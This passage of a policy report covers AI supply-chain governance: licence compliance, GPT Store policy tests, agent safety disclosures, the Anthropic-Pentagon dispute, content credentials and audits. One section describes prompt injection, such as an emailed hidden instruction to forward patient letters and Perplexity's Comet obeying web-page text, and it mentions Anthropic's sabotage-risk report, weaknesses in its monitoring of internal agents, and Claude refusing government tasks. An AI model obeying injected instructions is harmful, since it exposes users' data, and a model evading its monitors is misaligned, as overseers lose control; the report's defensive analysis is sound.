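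Two other studies from the same group also found that licence terms are often lost along the supply chain. The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues scanned the licence and notice files of about 136,000 projects and found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application conflicted with the model's licence. In February 2026, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues reported in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that only 27.59% of models preserved their datasets' copyright notices, and only 5.75% of applications preserved those of their models. That audit covered permissive licences, so developers seem to neglect licence terms in general, not just those that restrict use.

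Terms also get lost when developers adapt one model from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were adapted from others. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Licences tended to shift from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones, sometimes in violation of the original model's terms. Describing the supply chain as if it had a single model in the middle would miss these losses.

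None of these studies measured how people used the models. An application may have dropped StarCoder's terms without ever serving a forbidden purpose, and a firm may have ignored terms that it kept in its licence. McDuff and colleagues note that existing scanners can find code under such a licence but may not detect how people use it. They suggest public complaint sites and hidden marks in a model's output as partial remedies.

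The survival rates also cover only models that declare their training data, which make up 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues don't know whether developers who disclose their data follow licences better or worse than others. This matters less for the 35.5% in the 2025 study, because a model can be traced to an application without knowing its training data.

Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licence terms of a project's datasets and models beside the project's own licence, and warn developers about conflicts. With these changes, the two companies could fix licence conflicts in thousands of supply chains. The researchers also advise anyone who needs users to comply with a licence to add a contract or restrict who can download the files. A lab that required registration before download would know who received the weights from it, but not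 who received copies from those people.

### Chatbots on a lab's own service

OpenAI was especially well placed to enforce its usage policy in its GPT Store, where people publish chatbots customised with instructions, documents or connections to other services. OpenAI hosts these chatbots and reviews each one before publication, both automatically and by hand.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how well this worked. They chose three rules from OpenAI's policy at the time: no chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship, no academic dishonesty and no compromising other people's privacy. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacker", and evaluated 782 of the chatbots they found. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote five direct requests for something forbidden, such as instructions for secretly monitoring a person's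 online activity. GPT-4o then judged the answers against a more detailed version of the rule, and a chatbot failed if it gave even one forbidden answer.

By this measure, 58.7% of the chatbots broke the policy. The rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those related to cybersecurity. GPT-4o's judgments appear to have been reliable for direct requests, since they matched a human's on 39 of 40 answers. The researchers searched in areas where they expected violations, so 58.7% is not the rate for the whole store.

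To test whether customisation caused the failures, the researchers put the same requests to OpenAI's standard models. GPT-4 failed on 362 of the 688 sets of requests that they could repeat, or 53%, compared with 56% for the customised chatbots. Most of the failures therefore came from the underlying model. For example, one popular chatbot that its developer advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents wrote a complete university essay on request, apparently because the underlying model would do so too.

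Unlike the standard models, some of the romantic chatbots adopted the role of a partner or linked to outside companion services. OpenAI could have found many of these chatbots by searching its own store for "girlfriend". But a developer can't easily obey a rule against academic dishonesty if the lab's own model breaks it. Stricter reviews of developers would not fix that, so the lab would have to change the model or the rule.

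The researchers sent OpenAI their evidence. OpenAI replied after five days and asked them to report each chatbot separately on a public form, which was impractical for hundreds of cases. Two weeks later, seven of the chatbots had disappeared from the store. Cost hardly explains the lack of checks, since generating the requests and judging the answers for all 782 chatbots cost about $10.

OpenAI has since replaced the models in the study, so the rates may have changed. Nobody appears to have measured these rates for applications that companies build through a lab's paid interface, where a violation could do more harm than in a chatbot that writes essays. An initiative could ask each lab to test a random sample of its customers' applications in this way every year and publish the failure rate. The labs would need their customers' permission, which they could require in their usage policies.

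### What agent developers publish

Many newer applications are agents, which carry out a task in several steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these three labs' norms could in principle reach most of the market.

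Safety information is scarce. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. A system card is a report on a system's tests and risks. Only four agents had one that covered the agent and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models.

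Half of the agents came from developers that refer to an AI safety framework, and most had some evidence of compliance with general business standards, such as those for information security. Companies that sell agents to other businesses tended to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. Staufer and colleagues looked for the index's eight types of safety information for each agent and found nothing in 66% of cases for these business agents, compared with 44% for agents with a chat interface.

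The index relies on public information, so it may miss tests that developers run but don't publish. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. The index also excludes specialised agents, such as a program that drafts hospital letters.

### Why an application can fail when the model passed its tests

In the program that put one patient's diagnosis into another patient's letter, the model may have correctly summarised the record it received. The fault could lie in the code that looks up records, which the builder wrote and the lab never saw, in which case testing the model alone would not have caught it.

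A builder can also expose the model to inputs that the lab's tests did not cover. Suppose the hospital program reads incoming emails and can send replies. Someone could email it a hidden instruction to forward the last ten letters to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of Comet as an agent, although it was among the most autonomous systems they examined.

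A model that behaves safely as a chatbot may not behave safely as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research in which models were often more likely to comply with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots. It concludes that an agent's instructions, tools and surroundings also need to be safe.

Often nobody can examine the whole system. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents by filling in templates and runs them on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, and its customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance. The problem is worse when a platform lets customers choose between models, as nine of the 30 do, because a test of an agent with one model is weak evidence of how it behaves with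 another.

A norm should therefore require builders to test the finished application, with its real tools and permissions, and to repeat the tests whenever they or the lab change something important. The lab would have to announce changes to its model in advance. A small builder may be unable to write good tests, so the lab or the initiative could supply a standard set, including attempts at prompt injection. The builder would still have to add tests for its own product, such as whether the hospital program ever mixes up two patients with the same name.

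### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A small builder usually has to accept a lab's usage policy, but the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Negotiations over further use broke down last winter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted that nobody use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

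On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The government used its own supply chain to oppose a lab's norm. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

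The government had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, rejecting what she called the "Orwellian notion" behind them (SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). On August 27, she called the government's evidence "slim" and ruled that the designation before her was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

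The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April, it declined to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, and on September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required a finding of malice. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The judges also cited tasks Claude had supposedly refused to do for the government, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

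The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, while the Washington court rejected the company's constitutional claims. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wider importance. For now, contractors that use Claude in government work risk breaching their contracts.

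The government has a serious argument that a commander who relies on a model needs to know beforehand what it will refuse to do, and that an undisclosed restriction could endanger soldiers and civilians. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that trust was the main issue and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) said that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. In a democracy, elected officials and the law are supposed to decide what the military may do, and Anthropic's managers do not answer to voters or Congress for the limits they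 choose.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could stop buying a model it distrusts, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. The government replied that it had to act quickly. Yet the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and used it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. This suggests that the danger was not immediate, though it doesn't prove that the concern was insincere, because an army can't replace important software overnight.

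The two sides also describe the limits differently. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to many defence contractors. Accounts of the court cases mention only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Michael may have been exaggerating, or referring to Anthropic's standard customer terms. Publishing the exact clauses in dispute would settle this. An initiative could ask its members to publish their usage limits for government customers.

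The Iran war also showed that a lab may know little about how its model is used. The military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude, so Anthropic was at least one firm removed from the officers who chose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

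In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If Claude did help select the target, this would probably not have broken either of the two limits, as long as a person approved the strike. The limit on autonomous weapons covers who makes the decision, but not whether the intelligence is up to date or whether the person has time to check it.

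Anthropic could not easily have found out whether the military kept to the limits, because the relevant records are secret. A contract could give an inspector with a security clearance access to the logs, and let the inspector tell the lab only whether a breach had occurred. Palantir would have to accept the same terms and record which model produced each recommendation. The Pentagon would also have to agree, but it has already refused the limits the inspector would check.

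## One norm followed from standard to user: marking AI-made content

To check whether companies mark AI-made pictures, anyone can generate one, post it and look for a label, whereas outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon uses Claude because the Pentagon keeps that secret. Labs, camera makers and social media platforms have promised to support marking AI-made content, and they share a technical standard for it. This norm had the highest average score in the study of the White House commitments. That study relied on companies' documents, but reporters and researchers have also tested what the products do.

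### How Content Credentials and watermarks work

The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its Content Credentials are signed records, stored inside a picture, video, sound or document file, of where the file came from and how people have edited it. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street. A generator that follows the standard creates the credential in four steps, which C2PA (2025) describes in more technical terms:

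1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions: that it created the file, that AI made the content, and usually which tool did so and when.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and adds it to the record. Any later change to the file gives a different hash.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from an authority that has checked the company's identity shows whose key it is.
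4. It embeds the record in the file.

Software that reads the credential recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's trust list. If someone crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a new signed record that refers to the old one. The signature proves who made the statements in the credential, but not that the picture is truthful, so a photograph of a staged accident can have a valid credential.

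A screenshot loses the credential because the phone creates a new file from the pixels on the screen and copies nothing else. Uploading a file often loses it too, because platforms usually compress pictures and videos, and the compression software may leave the credential out. Copying the old credential into the compressed file would not be enough, because its hash would not match that file. The platform has to sign a new credential that refers to the old one, or at least read the old one before discarding it and show its own label.

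A generator watermarks a picture by altering its pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. Because the mark is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot. However, it can hold only a little information, and people can sometimes remove or forge it. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends using a watermark together with a credential, because the watermark can help software find a stored copy if the credential is lost. It also describes fingerprinting, in which software calculates a value from the picture and searches a database for a match. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, but its matches are only probable.

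### Who governs the standard

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects, hosts C2PA. In September 2024, C2PA's steering committee consisted of Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony and Truepic (C2PA, 2024). TikTok joined in July 2026. All of these are companies except the BBC, a public broadcaster, so C2PA is closer to an industry body than to the multi-stakeholder body it calls itself. Its hundreds of ordinary members include the camera maker Nikon and the Associated Press. Twitter was a member until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

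Membership is weak evidence that a company's products follow the standard. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. By May 14, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme, which checks that a product implements the standard correctly and securely. The programme was less than a year old and had a queue, so many of the other products may work well, but until they pass, buyers can rely only on the seller's claim that they do.

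### Do generators mark what they make?

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined 50 AI image generators and found a machine-readable mark, such as metadata or an invisible watermark, in the output of 19 (38%). Eight used invisible watermarks, and nine put a visible mark in the picture.

Almost all of the ten "end-to-end" providers, which build both the model and the product, used a machine-readable mark. Only about a quarter of the other 40 generators did. Like licence terms, the norm was much weaker among firms further from the lab. Sometimes these firms had no mark to pass on. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, the version for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

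A mark is of little use to the public if nobody outside the company can read it. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published in August 2026 by Indicator, which investigates digital deception, found public detectors for only six of 13 companies that make AI-generated content. Only one of those detectors recognised every image its own company's tool had made.

### Do platforms keep the mark and show a label?

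In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it on eight social platforms using their default settings. None of the platforms kept the credential. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

Indicator ran a much larger test that month, publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often missed content made with their own tools.

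Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

Many of these failures occurred because the generators and platforms used different formats, as IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains an older metadata field that can also identify AI-made pictures. Meta's generator used that field, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of Content Credentials. LinkedIn read both versions but not the IPTC field. Pinterest read the IPTC field and OpenAI's credentials, but not Google's. Each platform therefore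 recognised files from two of the three companies. If each company's tools supplied a third of the files, that would explain why both platforms scored 67%.

Instagram apparently did not read Content Credentials, and Meta's generator did not add them, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC recommends that generators write both formats. An initiative could also require platforms to read both, and give them shared test files to run before each software update. This would probably cost far less than developing a new detection technology.

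TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). This total includes items that creators labelled themselves. It does not show how many AI-made items TikTok missed.

### Where the marks disappear

| Step | Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator adds a machine-readable mark | Rijsbosch and colleagues | 50 image generators, published March 2025 | 19 of 50 (38%) |
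| Company's public detector recognises all of its own images | Indicator | 13 companies, August 2026 | 1 of 13 (7 had no detector) |
| Credential survives upload | The Washington Post | 1 Sora video on 8 platforms, October 2025 | 0 of 8 |
| Platform discloses that the video is synthetic or altered | The Washington Post | The same video | 1 of 8 |
| Platform labels the post | Indicator | 516 posts on 5 platforms, October 2025 | 169 of 516 (33%) |
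| Platform labels the post | Indicator | More than 200 files on 5 platforms, March 2026 | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |

Leading labs usually add some kind of mark to their content, and the largest measured loss occurs at the platform, which removes the mark, fails to read it or doesn't show the result. For content from smaller generators, much of the loss occurs earlier, because most of them added no mark in the 2025 study.

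The product of 38% and 33%, about 13%, is not the share of AI-made pictures that get a label. The 38% is a share of generators, not pictures, and a few popular generators probably make most of the pictures. Indicator used a different set of tools, and its 33% already reflects some files that had no readable mark, so multiplying would count some missing marks twice. The tests also took place at different times and mixed images with videos. To measure the rate for the whole chain, an initiative would have to follow the same files from a representative set of generators and check each file before upload, after upload and on the viewer's screen.

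### Missing labels and labels that don't work

Some of the platforms that failed these tests had promised to show labels, which makes their failure a case of policy-practice decoupling, but others had not. LinkedIn and TikTok had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-made video, so their failure in The Washington Post's test broke a promise. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. Snapchat appeared to have no connection to C2PA, so it had apparently never accepted the norm.

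Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA's work, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks platforms have the talent to implement the standard "tomorrow" and lack only the will. The mismatched formats suggest that coordination is also a problem, since a platform can follow one version of the standard and still miss a rival's files. In either case, repeating the tests would show whether a platform has fixed the problem.

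Means-ends decoupling occurs if viewers see the label but it doesn't affect what they believe. There is some evidence that labels can help. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labels effectively informed people that content was fake. But a label only helps if it appears before people watch and they notice it. Few viewers are likely to open YouTube's description, and The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that platforms don't always flag AI-made videos right away.

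People may also ask a chatbot whether a video is real. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on Sora videos. Even when the visible watermark was intact, xAI's Grok failed to identify 30% of the videos as AI-made and ChatGPT failed on 7.5%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. Grok attributed one fake video to "Sora News", a news organisation that does not exist.

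Partial labelling could make matters worse if viewers assume anything without a label is genuine. C2PA's advice about files without credentials is inconsistent. Its public explainer says not to distrust them for that reason alone, while its 2026 guidance recommends treating them "cautiously". As long as platforms remove most credentials, a missing one reveals very little about a file.

None of the platform tests asked viewers what they believed. An initiative could find out by showing the same videos to two randomly chosen groups, with labels for only one group, and asking both which events really happened. The labelled group should also see genuine videos and some fakes without labels, to test whether labelling makes people doubt the genuine videos or trust the unlabelled fakes more.

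### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate pictures, video, sound or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), this has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems put on the market from that date. An amending law gave older systems until December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

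Deployers have had a separate duty since August 2. They must tell people when a picture, video or recording is a deepfake, meaning AI-made or altered content that falsely appears authentic. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has properly reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The law exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*).

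On June 10, 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code for meeting these duties, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. According to the code, six independent experts wrote it in three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants. Providers who sign it agree to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to offer a free way to detect their content. IPTC (2026) notes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, though the code does not name it. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker does not have to try each company's detector in turn.

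The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list, although Adobe, Amazon and TikTok have had seats on C2PA's steering committee. These five companies still have to follow the law, but must show in some other way that they do.

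These duties apply mainly to the firms that make content, but the largest measured loss of marks from the leading labs' content occurs on platforms. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines generally did not treat platforms that only host other people's content as deployers. The draft encouraged those platforms to preserve marks but did not require them to. The EU's Digital Services Act places separate duties on very large platforms that spread deepfakes.

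The code forbids signatories from intentionally removing existing marks when their AI systems transform a file, but this rule doesn't cover an ordinary upload to a social network. Meta could therefore follow the code as a provider while Instagram kept discarding the marks in other companies' pictures. Signatories must also forbid their users to strip marks, but in The Washington Post's test the platforms stripped them. A lab usually has no contract with the platform where a customer posts a picture, so it can't use a flow-down clause to make the platform keep the marks. A California law signed in October 2025 addresses this step by requiring large platforms to make information about a file's origin "conspicuously available".

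## Auditing suppliers and signatories

Most safety norms, unlike those on labelling pictures, concern work that outsiders never see. For example, someone has to inspect a testing firm to find out whether it disconnects its machines. An audit is an inspection of this kind, made against stated criteria by a party not responsible for the practice. Its organiser has to decide what to examine, how much access to ask for, which firms to check, who pays the auditor and what to publish.

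### What to examine

Suppose a norm requires testing firms to isolate models from the internet. An auditor could read a firm's written procedure, watch an engineer set up a test, or try to open an outside website from a machine inside the test environment. Reading the procedure takes little effort, but it shows only what the firm intends. Watching the engineer shows whether staff can follow the procedure, at least with an auditor in the room. Trying to open a website is the most direct way to find an open connection like the one in Irregular's tests, but a connection that is closed during the audit could be opened later. To judge how likely that is, the auditor has to examine the procedure and how staff follow it.

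In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should examine the whole process of building an AI system as well as the finished product. One reason is that an attacker can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the model. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, whose safety nobody can judge from the end result alone.

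Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want auditors to look at a lab as a whole, including its hardware, its information security, the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. The auditor would verify the company's claims and also judge its practices against its policies, the law and industry best practice. Verifying claims is not enough by itself, because a company can pass that check by claiming very little.

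### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the procedural standard for managing AI that Microsoft accepts from its suppliers. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and justify leaving out any that the standard lists. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. A certification body first checks whether the management system is ready for audit and then whether staff follow it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

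Certification under the standard does not mean that a model is safe. A lab could in principle keep its certificate after finding that its model helps novices grow a virus, if the responsible manager accepted the risk under the lab's own criteria.

Each certificate also has a scope. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which hosts other companies' models. It covers how Amazon manages Bedrock, not whether the models hosted there are safe. Microsoft announced one in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its management system. A buyer should ask for the scope statement and the list of chosen controls, because a supplier may be selling a product that its certificate doesn't cover.

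ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, which already forbid a certifier to advise a client on the system it certifies. The new standard requires the audit team to understand AI and its risks, and the certifier to allow enough time for the audit, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The three companies announced their certificates before this standard existed, so a buyer should ask whether the certifier now meets it.

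### How much access to ask for

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At each higher level, the auditor has more access and takes less on trust. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs, requires the auditor to see more non-public information and examine risks across the company. Only the fourth level would let an auditor rule out that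 the company had deceived it about something important. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so a determined lab might still fool any auditor that an initiative could hire today.

Even limited access shows an auditor much more than a lab publishes. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also saw five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. In the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

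A supplier's auditor needs the right to enter and inspect, and that right has to be in the contract before any dispute arises. It should also cover the logs of past tests.

### Whom to sample

A lab may have hundreds of suppliers and thousands of customers, too many to audit each year, so the auditor has to take a sample. Suppose that 5% of a large group of suppliers are in breach and the auditor picks suppliers at random. Each one picked has a 95% chance of being clean, so the chance that *n* of them are all clean is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, this figure has to be 0.05 or lower:

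*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The auditor therefore needs 59 checks, which give a 95.1% chance of finding at least one supplier in breach. With 58, the chance is just under 95%.

The number of checks needed falls when the group is small, because each compliant supplier the auditor rules out makes the remaining ones more likely to be in breach. If ten of 200 suppliers are in breach, 51 checks are enough. If two of 40 are in breach, the auditor needs 31 checks and might as well visit all 40.

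The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach it comes across. An auditor that notices only half of them needs roughly twice as many checks.

| Share of suppliers in breach | Checks needed if the auditor notices every breach | Checks needed if it notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

If 59 random checks find no breaches, the initiative can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of suppliers are in breach, but 3% may well be. Detecting rare accidents takes far larger samples. Anthropic's first search found about one harmful run in 23,500. At that rate, an auditor would have to read about 70,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, which is only practical with software.

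The calculation doesn't hold if visits are announced, because a supplier can correct the breach for the day. A labelling firm told to expect an auditor on Monday can send home its underpaid temporary workers on Friday. Although 5% of suppliers are still in breach, a smaller, unknown share will be in breach when the auditor visits.

An audit can miss every breach if the audited company chooses the sample. If a lab has 1,000 suppliers with 50 in breach, and it nominates 59 of the other 950, the auditor will find no breaches however carefully it looks. This can happen even if the lab is honest, because it will naturally suggest the suppliers it knows best. The auditor should get the full list of suppliers, check it against the lab's payment records, and draw the names itself.

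An auditor may still want to visit firms it has reason to suspect, such as one with an unusually low price. This helps it find breaches, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are. An initiative can do both if it reports the two sets of results separately.

### Who pays, and what older industries found

Factory audits often miss breaches. In *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021), Sarosh Kuruvilla examined about 40,000 audits from a large auditing company, covering 2011 to 2017, and found that about 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information. A factory might keep one set of wage records for its managers and another for inspectors. Clothing brands had been auditing factories for about two decades by then, so experience alone had not solved the problem.

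*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits to find what predicted the number of violations an audit team recorded. Teams recorded fewer when one of their members had audited the factory before, when they had less experience or training, when all of them were men, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. The study could not observe the true number of violations, and the teams were not assigned at random. Some teams may therefore have recorded fewer violations because they audited better factories, though it seems unlikely that a factory's true conditions would depend on the sex of its auditors.

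*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports much stronger evidence on payment, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required polluting plants to hire a private auditor, and each plant chose and paid its own. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. In this system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

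Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. The regulator had not changed the limits or the penalties, so more accurate reports seem to have been enough to bring about these cuts.

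The old system's auditors caught at best about one breach in eight. An auditor that performed equally badly on AI suppliers would need about 500 random checks, instead of 59, to have a 95% chance of reporting a breach at the 5% rate. An initiative with a fixed budget would therefore probably do better to pay for fewer, more independent audits.

The researchers changed selection, payment and rechecking together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. An initiative that copies only central payment may get a much smaller effect.

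### What carries over to AI

AI audits have the same conflict of interest, because a lab or supplier that hires its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. An initiative could collect fees from its members, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of the work. It could also rotate the individual auditors, because Short and colleagues found that audits reported fewer violations when an individual auditor returned to a factory.

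However, pollution is much easier to measure than the adequacy of a lab's safeguards. Two technicians with the same instrument should get the same reading from a chimney, and the law sets a limit to compare it with. There is no agreed instrument for safeguards, so two honest auditors may disagree, and a recheck can't easily show whether either was careless. A norm with six clear parts reduces this problem, because a second auditor can check whether a test environment was isolated, or what a labelling firm paid, almost as objectively as a technician measures smoke.

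Another difference is that Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, while only a handful of labs train frontier models and few organisations can evaluate them. Choosing at random among three evaluators adds little independence, and a new evaluator may need months to learn a lab's systems. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's reports, models or monitoring. Familiarity with Anthropic and its systems could make METR more lenient, but it may also help METR find problems. In March 2026, a METR employee discovered several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

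The Gujarat design fits suppliers and deployers better than labs. There are many labelling firms and application builders, much of what they are required to do can be measured, and an ordinary auditing firm could learn to check it.

If the lab keeps an exact copy of the model and the test environment, a second team can repeat the test months later under the same conditions, which inspectors can't do when they test emissions from a chimney.

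### What to publish

If an auditor is not allowed to publish its findings, the public has to rely on the company's summary, but publishing everything may reveal trade secrets or how to steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Because a model can change within days, they also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

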